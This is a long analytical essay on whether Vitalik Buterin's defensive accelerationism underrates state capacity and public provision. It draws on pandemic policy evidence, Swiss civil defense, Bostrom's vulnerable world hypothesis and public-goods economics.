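# Does defensive accelerationism underrate state capacity and public provision?

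## What defensive accelerationism proposes and what state capacity means

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that societies should speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and build them in forms that do not give central authorities more power. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023. Much of the protection he has in mind, such as watching for epidemics, keeping infrastructure running and restraining dangerous AI, looks like government work. This raises the question of whether d/acc's supporters want the results of competent government without giving government a role in producing them.

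### The proposal

Buterin set out defensive accelerationism in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a looser movement with instincts similar to Andreessen's, was gaining followers at the same time. Its adherents see unrestricted progress in AI as a solution to humanity's problems, according to *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an article in *Science*.

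Buterin agreed with the accelerationists on much. He thought that even a ten-year delay to technology in general would do enormous harm, and he accused the US Food and Drug Administration of being far too willing to hold up new drugs. But he disagreed with them about the direction of technology. He argued that if profit alone decides, people will build too much of some technologies and too little of others, and will not automatically choose the ones that limit the damage the rest can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed in 2002 that people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. This policy is called differential technology development.

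Buterin added a condition about power to Bostrom's policy. *d/acc*, a chapter of the online book *Technological Metamodernism*, explains that this condition matters because a world government with perfect surveillance could fully carry out Bostrom's policy by stopping every dangerous project and spending heavily on defenses. In his restatement, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin asked for technologies that shift the balance between attack and defense toward defense without relying on more power for centralized authorities. The "d" therefore stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

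He thinks the two requirements support each other, because small, free communities can survive when defense is easy, whereas easy attack leads people to fight until someone strong enough rules them all. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made invasion hard and so left room for a country that gives power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. But the example also counts slightly against him, because cantons are governments that tax, police and run schools. The Swiss case is evidence that a country can spread power among governments, not that it can do without them.

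Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains. Physical defense covers large things, chiefly infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine online during the war. Biological defense works at the scale of viruses, and here he wants, among other things, open-source vaccines that people around the world could have within a month of a pandemic's start. The other two domains concern information, and he divides them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they readily agree, such as a thief emptying a digital wallet. One cyber defense is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a person prove she is a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen she is. Information defense covers cases where agreement is harder, such as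 misinformation. His model there is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on X (formerly Twitter) when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

"Decentralized" often describes how people use these technologies rather than how they are made. A household can run a solar panel or a satellite dish but cannot manufacture either, and a single company, SpaceX, operates all of Starlink's satellites.

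Early in the 2023 essay, Buterin rejects the view that the best anyone should attempt is today's world with "less greed and more public healthcare". This line most invites the charge of neglecting the state, though in context he is complaining about low ambition, not criticizing public hospitals. He later credits an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, with the recovery of the ozone layer, and says government research funding helped make solar power cheap. He also tells public health advocates that d/acc could offer them a longer-term vision. Still, if he saw public health systems as a city's main defense against epidemics, he probably would not have chosen them as his example of a timid goal.

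### State capacity and the jobs of government

State capacity means a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. It takes money, staff, information and some means of enforcement, and a government can have one of these and lack the others. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), a paper on how human-level AI might affect liberal states, describes a tax department that adopted a fraud-detection model. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but follow-up was slow and patchy because the department had no settled procedure for acting on the findings. Missing capacity can also distort enforcement. The paper attributes the high audit rate among low-income Americans who claim a particular tax credit partly to the tax agency's software, which selects those returns because they are simple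 enough for it to process.

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of power that people often conflate when they call a government "strong". Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with society, and infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach into society and get policies carried out. A state can have much of one and little of the other. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", which describes a ruler who may command anything but has little effect on life in a distant village. A democracy with a working tax office and health service is in roughly the opposite position. Buterin fears that AI will give despots the infrastructural power they have always lacked. People who praise state capacity generally want infrastructural power without despotism, and much of the disagreement is over whether a society can have that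 combination.

Bullock and colleagues think a state can be capable without becoming despotic, though with difficulty. They borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order, protect rights or provide basic services, and a "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses society. The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to enlarge their power, and because new technology can shift the balance between them at any time. Someone who accepts this view can consistently want a more capable state and also fear one.

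"State capacity" has lately become a slogan as well. In *Rethinking State Capacity*, Vaheesan and Callaci note that scholars used the term for a state's ability to pursue its goals independently of powerful social groups, whereas popular writers such as Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson use it to complain about the procedures by which governments constrain themselves. Vaheesan and Callaci doubt this popular diagnosis. They attribute California's failure to build high-speed rail mainly to thin funding and inexperience, and they argue that the value of capacity depends on what a state does with it and how. Buterin's complaint about the drug regulator is of the popular kind, but the charge against him concerns what money, staff and practice allow a government to do that scattered individuals cannot.

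State capacity covers five different jobs, which indoor air can illustrate. A government can fund research into lamps that kill airborne viruses. It can buy filters by the hundred thousand. It can provide clean air itself, by employing people to install and maintain equipment in public buildings. It can regulate, by setting a ventilation standard that landlords must meet. It can also compel, by closing a building or ordering people to stay home. Public provision, in the strict sense, means that the government supplies the thing itself, and many governments that fund and regulate extensively provide rather little.

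Buterin objects to some of these jobs more than others. He has no objection to governments paying for solar research, but he hopes to avoid "the sledgehammer of social compulsion", by which he means mandates. Evidence that governments are good at paying for vaccines does not show that they should force anyone to take them, and a bad experience with mandates is not evidence about who should run the waterworks.

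### The criticism in four steps

In economics, a public good is one that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid for it and that one person can use without leaving less for others. For example, a warning that a new virus has turned up in a city's sewage benefits everyone in the city, including those who paid nothing toward the laboratory. People are therefore tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the good while letting others pay. If enough people do, the warning never comes. Whether a good is public does not depend on who supplies it. A mask from the health ministry is a private good because only one person can wear it, while free software published by volunteers is a public good.

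With these terms in hand, the case against d/acc runs as follows:

1. The defenses that d/acc wants are largely public goods, or work only if nearly everyone has them.
2. Only capable states have supplied such things at scale.
3. d/acc offers no adequate substitute for the state.
4. So d/acc underrates the state.

Buterin accepts much of the opening claim. He wrote in 2023 that work on biological defense would go more smoothly if its results were open source, free to users and "protected as public goods". The claim doesn't hold for everything on his list, since a secure phone mainly protects the person who bought it. But the success he imagines depends heavily on coverage. In the 2025 essay, he describes a 2042 pandemic that disappears within two months, though a generation earlier the disease might have been five times worse than Covid. Heavy air filtering has already cut transmission. About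 60% of people then put on masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus, and stay home when they test positive. This brings the reproduction number, R (the average number of people each case infects), below 1, so the outbreak shrinks.

Even on the generous assumption that the cooperative 60% infect no one, transmission falls only to 40% of what it was. R then ends below 1 only if the filters had already brought it under 2.5, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Those filters have to be running in the offices, schools and trains of people who never thought about pandemics. Buterin's story also includes wastewater monitoring and vaccine-making equipment in "any modern medical facility", but he leaves open who runs the sewers and the hospitals. In the *d/acc* chapter's companion scenario, set in Bangkok in 2045, neither governments nor corporations own the thousands of air sensors, but residents still look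 up the odds of an outbreak on the city's public health dashboard.

Three sets of historical cases test whether only capable states have supplied such protections: the contracts that governments signed for COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew the vaccines would work, how countries with stronger and weaker public-health systems fared, and the public works that cleaned city water and air. The critic's case looks weakest in computer security, where companies and volunteers made most of the recent gains Buterin lists. These include protected chips inside phones, browsers that wall off web applications from a user's files, and hardened operating systems such as GrapheneOS. It is less clear that their work reaches a hospital with old machines and no security staff. The record on power grids, hospitals and shared software provides evidence on this.

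Possible substitutes include philanthropy, social pressure, legal liability and quadratic funding, a matching scheme that gives more to projects with many small contributors than to projects with a few large ones. Buterin has tried some of these himself. Ethereum's community did not want any single program to control more than half of the network, and its social pressure helped bring the share of the dominant one, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%. This was a kind of regulation without a regulator, but Buterin stresses how much deliberate effort it took and worries that such a balance is unstable.

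Stopping harm proved harder than rewarding good work. Buterin once proposed letting donors in a quadratic funding round pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful. Lots of people hated the idea, and he concluded that decentralized ways of dealing with harms are socially very hard to build. His experience lends some support to the claim that d/acc lacks a substitute for the state's power to regulate and compel. Whether the claim also holds for funding depends on what private donors and quadratic funding have paid for, and for how long.

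The conclusion that d/acc underrates the state also assumes that a state capable of supplying these defenses would not itself become the greater danger. Buterin replies that central authority is often the source of the risk, and a reader who agrees with him could accept every other premise and still think that d/acc rates the state about right. "Underrates" could mean either denying that the state is useful or taking its usefulness for granted. The 2023 essay mostly takes it for granted, though Buterin does tell libertarians there that d/acc accepts government interventions, at least where cultural ones fail, to prevent much worse losses of freedom later. How far the criticism holds depends on what overseeing advanced AI requires of governments, and on what Buterin has since said, up to 2026, that governments should do.

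### Who makes the argument

These four steps are a reconstruction from the work of people who do not form a camp. The bluntest attack on Buterin's politics came a year before d/acc existed, in Jacobin's *There Is No Leftist Case for Crypto* (2022), a review of his essays on cryptocurrency. *The Socialist Case for Blockchain*, a blog post, summarizes the reviewer as complaining that Buterin switches from politics to technology whenever the question of social good comes up. The complaint is easy to extend to d/acc, although the reviewer was writing about blockchains rather than epidemics.

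The nearest thing to an outright objection to d/acc itself came two days after the essay appeared. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that safety is an undersupplied public good and that Buterin had not said how the market must change to supply it. Nielsen did not call for public provision. The *d/acc* chapter was written by a sympathizer, which makes its concessions useful to critics. It concedes that blockchain-based funding of public goods between 2021 and 2025 relied on subsidized tokens and proved unsustainable when markets fell. According to the chapter, the ultimate hope is that governments and large institutions will provide steady money, which they will do only if the new methods demonstrably outperform ordinary grant-making.

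Writers on state capacity and AI are closer to Buterin than one might guess. Three months before d/acc had a name, Samuel Hammond published *AI and Leviathan* (2023) through the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He asked readers to imagine cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could change their norms about privacy, adapt with thicker walls and lead underwear, or ban the glasses and build a state intrusive enough to enforce the ban. Hammond suggested that accelerating defensive AI might be the best hope of making adaptation the easier path, which is nearly what d/acc proposes. He also thought liberal democracy could give way either to an AI-run surveillance state or to the collapse of governments that fail to adapt. Both sides can therefore draw on his paper, d/acc's critics for the danger of collapse and Buterin for the danger of surveillance.

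In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock say their proposal would help d/acc. They want governments to hold off on heavy AI regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the information, expertise and legal authority they would need to regulate well, because institutions with those capacities take years to build. Their argument to someone who shares Buterin's views is that a government caught unprepared by an AI emergency will have few options besides drastic central action, so anyone who wants AI development to stay open and democratic has a reason to want a capable state in place beforehand.

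## Why its advocates distrust central power

People who share Buterin's distrust of central power sometimes object that rulers can do too much, and sometimes that officials with limited powers used them badly. The difference matters for the case against d/acc, because a government that failed through incompetence is a reason to build a better one, while harm done by an effective government is a reason to keep it weak.

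### Rulers who can watch everyone

The emperor in Buterin's proverb was far away in practice because he had little attention to spare and had to delegate to local agents, who diluted his orders. Buterin grants in *My techno-optimism* that this let local strongmen steal and oppress where no higher authority reached them. But it also limited how bad life could get under a bad ruler. Modern transport made distance less of a limit on rulers, and he thinks this partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI may now remove the limit on rulers' attention.

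Buterin fears that AI would reduce the number of people needed to control a country, so that an elite of 500, or even a board of five, could do it. In 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees. By comparison, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as well over 100,000 informants. At OpenAI's ratio of staff to customers, it would have needed about 80 people.

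The comparison is loose because policing, unlike answering questions, still requires people to make arrests. Buterin expects machines to take over that job too. He credits people who balked at orders with preventing nuclear wars and letting the Berlin Wall open, and a robot army would have no such people. A ruler with such an army could also start a war without first persuading anyone that it was just.

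In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin, who was born in Russia, described how police there already use surveillance against protesters. They let a protest go ahead, identify the participants afterward from camera footage, and knock on their doors days or months later. He believes Russian forces used the same method in occupied parts of Ukraine. In his view, opponents of older tyrannies could regroup somewhere out of reach, but a regime with enough surveillance might leave them no such place and so last forever. If he is right, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning is a poor guide, because a society that allowed such a regime could not correct the mistake later.

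In Russia the fault is plainly too much state power, and a more competent police force would make matters worse. But holding information does not by itself make anyone a despot. Nielsen was puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet do so much less harm. The usual answers, that Apple has no police and that customers can leave, did not satisfy him. The full explanation presumably involves courts, competitors and customers, and a state can face similar checks.

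### Powers that outlive the emergency

Tyranny is more likely to arise through the process Buterin describes in *d/acc*, in which attack becomes easy and someone takes charge as protector and never gives up the role, than through a government's open declaration. Ordinary emergency law provides milder examples. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than forty years. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. Within weeks the authorities used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit, and by the time it ended two years later, parliament had written several of its powers into ordinary law.

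Singapore's experience is closer to d/acc's concerns because it involved a public health tool. In 2020 the government introduced TraceTogether, an app and wearable token that recorded which people had been near one another, and promised to use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. A lack of state capacity does not explain this, since Singapore has one of the most capable governments in the world. The data was useful to the police, and an older law on criminal procedure allowed them to request it.

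Apple and Google had meanwhile built a different contact-tracing system, in which each phone kept its own record of nearby phones and checked it against a list of infected users' codes. There was no central record of contacts for the police to demand, which makes the system one of the clearest examples of d/acc's method. But without that record, epidemiologists could not see who had infected whom, and the system still depended on health authorities to run the tests and confirm positive results.

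Governments can also limit their own powers. After the outcry, Singapore's parliament restricted police use of the data to a short list of serious crimes. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year expiry date, and most of its temporary powers lapsed on schedule in March 2022. Emergency powers tend to spread, but legislatures that work properly have stopped them from spreading. Buterin would prefer not to depend on legislatures for this, and there seems to be little reason to do so where a design like Apple and Google's works nearly as well.

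### Easy defense, the Swiss and the hill peoples

Buterin also argues, more hopefully, that a society with good defenses needs less coercion. A secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of individual hackers, and nobody has to hunt down superspreaders if vaccines arrive quickly. His historical examples are mountainous Switzerland and island states, which are hard to invade but easy to trade with. Politics was more coercive on the open steppes of Eurasia, where armies could ride in from any side.

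Mountains explain less about Switzerland than this suggests. Most Swiss live on the plateau between the Alps and the Jura. French troops overran the country in 1798 and replaced the old confederation with a centralized republic that lasted five years. In 1815 the larger European powers formally recognized Swiss neutrality, which suited them. Afghanistan also has mountains and a long record of exhausting invaders, but few people would call it liberal.

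The Swiss state has also compelled people to do a great deal. The constitution obliges every Swiss man to do military service or a civilian substitute, and most of those who do neither must pay a tax of 3% of their income. In a 2013 referendum, 73% of voters chose to keep conscription. Since the 1960s, federal law has aimed to give every inhabitant a place in a protective shelter close to home. People who build new housing must include a shelter or pay into a fund for public ones, and the country now has about nine million places, roughly one per resident.

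Switzerland's basement shelters are nearly a perfect d/acc technology. They protect people, can't be used to attack anyone, and are spread across thousands of separate buildings. They exist because the law required somebody to pay for them. The Swiss example therefore equally supports both Buterin's belief that defense and freedom go together and the critic's belief that defense on this scale takes a state that can oblige people to contribute. The Swiss have mostly consented to this obligation by voting, which is what people mean when they ask for infrastructural power without despotism.

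Local control has not always served freedom in Switzerland. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small canton, refused to let women vote in cantonal affairs until the Federal Supreme Court ordered it in 1990.

Buterin's other example is Zomia, a name for the highlands that run from central Vietnam to northeastern India. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many of its peoples descend from fugitives who went uphill to escape the taxes, forced labor, conscription and slavery of the valley kingdoms. On his account, they chose ways of living that made them hard to rule. They moved their fields often, grew root crops that could stay in the ground, where tax collectors could not easily count or seize them, and may even have given up writing.

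Historians and anthropologists have disputed much of this. Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, objected in 2010 that Scott had thin documentary evidence for large-scale flight into the hills. He added that people in the interior of Borneo farmed and organized themselves in similar ways, though they had no comparable kingdoms to flee. The anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson argued that highlanders often sought trade and alliances with lowland courts. Scott himself recorded that some hill societies raided their neighbors for slaves, so people could still dominate others without a state.

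Even if Scott is right, his book supports one of Buterin's arguments more than the other. Scott wrote that his account stops applying around the mid-twentieth century, because roads, aircraft and telephones had let states reach the hills. That is good evidence for the fear that technology closes the last refuges from the state. But the hill peoples mostly defended themselves by leaving, so they are not an example of a stateless society that built costly defenses and kept them running. Moving uphill would also do little against a virus that arrives by plane or an attack on a hospital's computers.

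### Did the center cause the damage in the pandemic?

Buterin uses three examples from COVID-19 to argue in *d/acc* that central authorities are often the source of danger. Governments may have paid for the research that started the pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. In his 2023 essay, he also complains that regulators were slow to approve tests and vaccines.

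**Research funding.** Buterin wrote only that such research "may have been the source" of Covid-19, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. The WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence favored a spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared early viral sequences or safety information from laboratories in Wuhan. Among American intelligence agencies, the FBI leaned toward a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and the CIA did so with low confidence. Several others leaned toward a natural origin, also with low confidence.

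The funding is better documented. Between 2014 and 2019, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance. In 2021 the NIH disclosed that one experiment under the grant had produced a modified bat coronavirus that made mice sicker, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. The NIH also said the viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it. If the NIH is right, the grant had no direct role in the pandemic, but that does not refute Buterin's point, because the Wuhan institute is itself a Chinese state laboratory.

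If there was a leak, the state may have been too strong or too careless. In 2023 the inspector general of the US health department found that the NIH had not monitored the awards effectively and had missed chances to oversee the research. The government was able to pay for dangerous work but unable to supervise it. Less public money would have meant less of this particular work. But private laboratories can leak too, and stopping the riskiest experiments everywhere requires inspectors with the power to close a laboratory.

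On March 28, 2020, the WHO tweeted as a "fact" that COVID-19 was not airborne. In early July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, an appeal supported by 239 scientists. Days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule out spread through aerosols (fine particles that hang in the air) in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described this route more clearly in April 2021 and used the word "airborne" on a public information page on December 23, 2021, almost 21 months after its denial. In the meantime, many institutions focused on disinfecting surfaces and keeping people a fixed distance apart, measures that do little about the air shared by everyone in a room.

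Buterin blames "centralized epistemology", by which he means that too many people took their beliefs from one body. The episode fits his description well. The scientists who corrected the mistake were a loose group, many of them from fields such as aerosol physics that had little standing in the WHO's infection-control advice. Yet the WHO cannot order any country to do anything. Its influence came from other people's deference, which its expertise was too narrow to justify. Japan's government was already telling residents in March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact, which shows that a national authority with good advisers could do better than the international one. Several competent centers would have helped, as would outsiders whom officials listened to.

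Of the four complaints, the one about mandates comes nearest to a case of too much power, although the results differ by country and by kind of mandate. In *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes, and the economy* (2022), Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues studied rules in France, Italy and Germany that required proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter restaurants and similar places. They estimated that, compared with a modeled scenario without the rules, the certificates raised vaccination rates by 13 percentage points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany, and prevented about 6,400 deaths across the three countries by the end of 2021.

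American evidence is less favorable. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) compared US states that imposed vaccine mandates with states that banned vaccine requirements. They found no difference in initial COVID-19 vaccination, and lower uptake of boosters and flu shots in the states with mandates. Anger at compulsion may explain this. In an experiment Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm reported in 2016, making one hypothetical vaccination compulsory angered people who already disliked vaccines and made them 39% less likely to accept a second, voluntary one. The European certificates let people get tested instead, which may have reduced some of the anger.

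The longer backlash extends to older vaccines. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that 82% of American adults thought healthy children should have to be vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella to attend public school. By December 2022 the health research organization KFF found that 71% did. Exemptions among kindergartners from one or more required vaccines rose from 2.5% in the 2019–20 school year to 3.6% in 2024–25. Nobody can say how much of this the mandates caused, since misinformation and party loyalty had the same effect. But if the mandates caused even a modest share, a fair assessment has to weigh that against the lives they saved. Buterin's claim that the effects may last for decades is still a guess.

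Early in February 2020, the US government declared an emergency that was supposed to speed up COVID-19 testing. Hospital and university laboratories could normally use tests they had developed themselves, but the emergency rules required them to get authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Meanwhile, the test that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent to public laboratories was faulty. The FDA relaxed its policy on February 29, after a month in which the country had little ability to detect the virus. The FDA had kept other laboratories from providing the testing that the CDC had failed to provide, so Buterin's complaint about power and the critic's complaint about capacity are both right.

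South Korea's government also controlled which tests laboratories could use, and it approved the first company's test about a week after meeting manufacturers in late January. Its officials had prepared an emergency procedure after an earlier outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. The faulty American kits showed that somebody has to check whether a test works, even if libertarians can reasonably say that requiring no permission would have been quicker still.

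The FDA's final review delayed Covid vaccines less than the complaint implies. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorization on November 20, 2020, and received it on December 11, nine days after Britain authorized the vaccine. Those days mattered because about 2,000 Americans were dying each day, though the first doses were too few to have saved most of them. Earlier choices about how to run trials probably caused a longer delay. Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours that getting powerful vaccines within a year showed how much technology can do, and governments had bought many of those vaccines in advance.

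### Monopoly or delay

Even if AI is dangerous enough to justify central control, someone has to be chosen to hold that control. Buterin concluded from polls he ran on three platforms in 2023 that people do not trust any particular institution with that power. The polls asked people to choose between a ten-year delay in advanced AI for everyone and a ten-year head start for a single group, which was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

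The samples were small, as Buterin acknowledged, and Nielsen pointed out a larger problem. Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to money issued by states, so one would expect them to dislike a monopoly whoever holds it. Running the poll nine times with similar people does not remove that bias. The result is also hard to read as a vote against central power, because stopping every company and army in the world from building something for ten years would take enormous enforcement. Respondents may have preferred a power that restrains everyone to one that favors a particular group. Buterin partly saw this, and asked whether banning the most advanced research outright, and requiring open source for what remained legal, might be more popular than licensing a few developers.

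In his 80,000 Hours interview, Vitalik Buterin argued that governments distrust one another, so distrust of authority is not peculiar to American libertarians. Many people might accept their own government as ruler of the world, but far fewer would accept one picked at random from the American, Russian and Chinese governments. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he tended to trust officials because he had grown up in well-run Australia, and Buterin replied that he came from "Mother Russia". Neither man's upbringing shows what a particular government will do, but a plan for the whole world has to work for people with either background.

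Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026) applied the same argument to private companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a fallback plan in which the AI companies most concerned with safety race ahead of the rest, pause at the most dangerous point, and use their lead to make one system safe before a reckless rival catches up. Buterin replied with an idea from Alexander's own earlier writing, that people should prefer weapons that work better for good people than for bad ones. Logical argument is such a weapon, at least in good conditions, but violence and racing for a lead are not, because they work equally well for anyone who is sure of being on the right side. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he added that several companies following the plan at once would start to see one another as the threat.

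*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he too preferred a mutual pause that included governments, and regarded a pause among the safety-minded companies as second best. The two men are closer on that first choice than their exchange suggests. They differ over what to do if governments can't manage it, so they disagree partly about how far to rely on state capacity that does not yet exist.

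### If the world is vulnerable

The most serious case for central power rests on the premise that technology will one day let almost anyone destroy a great deal, not on the premise that rulers are good. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or gray, meaning beneficial or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nothing in the physics known at the time ruled this out, and people were lucky that bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories.

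Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves problems between states, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, quotes his definition of devastation, which is destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

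Motives are hard to change, so Bostrom focuses on the other two conditions. He would give states the ability to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and give the world a way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. To show how far the policing might go, he describes a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads sound and video for machines to interpret in real time.

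Bostrom does not quite recommend surveillance and global government, though critics often read him that way. As a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out, he says the strength of the case for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he discusses their dangers. He does think there is already some reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, though other considerations might outweigh it. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is moving toward scenarios like the easy bomb and warned about the costs of relying too much on governance.

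A simple calculation shows why Bostrom wants policing to be nearly perfect. If *N* people have the means to cause a catastrophe and each does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a million capable people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, that is about 63%. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the yearly risk falls to about 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is still about 63%.

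In *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay, Buterin answered worries of this kind by arguing that defensive technology open to everyone makes it safer for power to stay dispersed. He can use the same formula. A vaccine or an air filter that makes 99% of attempts fail lowers the risk as much as police who catch 99% of attackers, and it doesn't require anyone to wear a tag. If both protections worked this well and their failures were independent, the risk over a century would drop to about 1%. On these assumptions, defense and policing multiply each other's effect, so a society with good defenses could manage with much less intrusive policing, though it might still want some.

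The reply is less convincing where no defense exists. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap and immensely destructive methods that are almost impossible to govern once people know them. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. Fire is almost unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to strip oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a single well-placed spark could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would be safe only until they understood the planet's chemistry. A nuclear bomb made from glass and a battery would pose a similar problem, since no filter or vaccine protects a city from a nuclear explosion.

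Nielsen thought ignorance might be the only workable protection against such recipes, so he called d/acc sensible in a friendly world but only "a good start" in a vulnerable one. Yet he also observed that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on its surroundings, which helps Buterin's case. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little in another whose immune systems already recognize it. Fire is less frightening in a city with flame-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Defense can therefore keep some recipes from being ruinous, most plausibly in biology, but it has to be in place nearly everywhere before anyone discovers them.

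Nobody knows how many would remain. Nielsen considers the hypothesis an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He dislikes Bostrom's tags as much as Buterin does, but instead of rejecting surveillance, he asks whether people could design a kind that protects liberty, with strong guarantees about what it can detect and what it must ignore. He sees much room for improvement because most existing systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and few split the work among parties with different motives. He offers the messaging app Signal as a hint of what might be possible, since its makers seem to put their users first, although they built it to keep users' secrets and have never had to catch anyone.

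## Who pays for protection that benefits everyone

Defense can replace some policing only if it is in place nearly everywhere, and somebody has to pay for that. Nielsen saw this as a gap in d/acc and asked how the market would have to change. For climate change, economists usually suggest a price on carbon, which makes pollution expensive and clean power more profitable. Buterin proposed no equivalent for safety. He relied mostly on people's values, asking engineers to be choosier about what they build, and Nielsen doubted that this was enough to solve a public goods problem. He noted that even the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created.

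Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that "how to actually fund it" was one of the two criticisms of defensive accelerationism he had heard most, and he conceded that a good slogan needs some kind of "teeth" behind it.

Commercial investment can solve part of the problem. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, launched a program for defensive technology that year, paying founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. That works for products that protect the buyer, such as a secure phone. Nielsen's question is about the rest of Buterin's list, where most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer.

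### The town that does not test its sewage

Suppose a town of 1,000 people could test its sewage for new viruses, and each dollar spent on testing saves every resident half a cent in illness and lost work. Each dollar then saves the town $5 in total. If everyone gives $10, the town raises $10,000, and each resident saves $50 and comes out $40 ahead.

But a resident who keeps her $10 loses only five cents of protection. She comes out $49.95 ahead, and her neighbors have the same incentive. If they all keep their money, the town raises nothing and everyone forgoes the $40.

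*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) calculates how far donations fall short if people are selfish and each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before. A town should keep spending on shared protection until the next dollar brings its residents one dollar of benefit in total, but a selfish resident stops giving when the next dollar brings one dollar of benefit to her alone. With 1,000 identical residents, donations stop while another dollar would still do $1,000 of good. Real people are more generous than this, but their generosity tends not to keep up with the size of the group.

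A town council solves the problem by taxing everyone $10. Buterin and his coauthors, the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, call the democratic nation state perhaps the most important institution for providing public goods, and think it usually gets closer to the right amount of spending than private giving does. But they object that majority voting doesn't account for how much each person would gain. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 residents would each gain $100 from better ventilation in public buildings, the other 600 would gain nothing, and the work would cost everyone $20 in tax. The project would provide $40,000 in benefits for $20,000, but it would lose the vote by 600 to 400.

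The three also thought majorities would neglect what they called "entrepreneurial" public goods, whose value few people understand at the time they need funding. Much of what d/acc's supporters want fit that description before 2020, when hardly any voter had an opinion about, for example, lamps that kill airborne viruses.

### Quadratic funding and its pool

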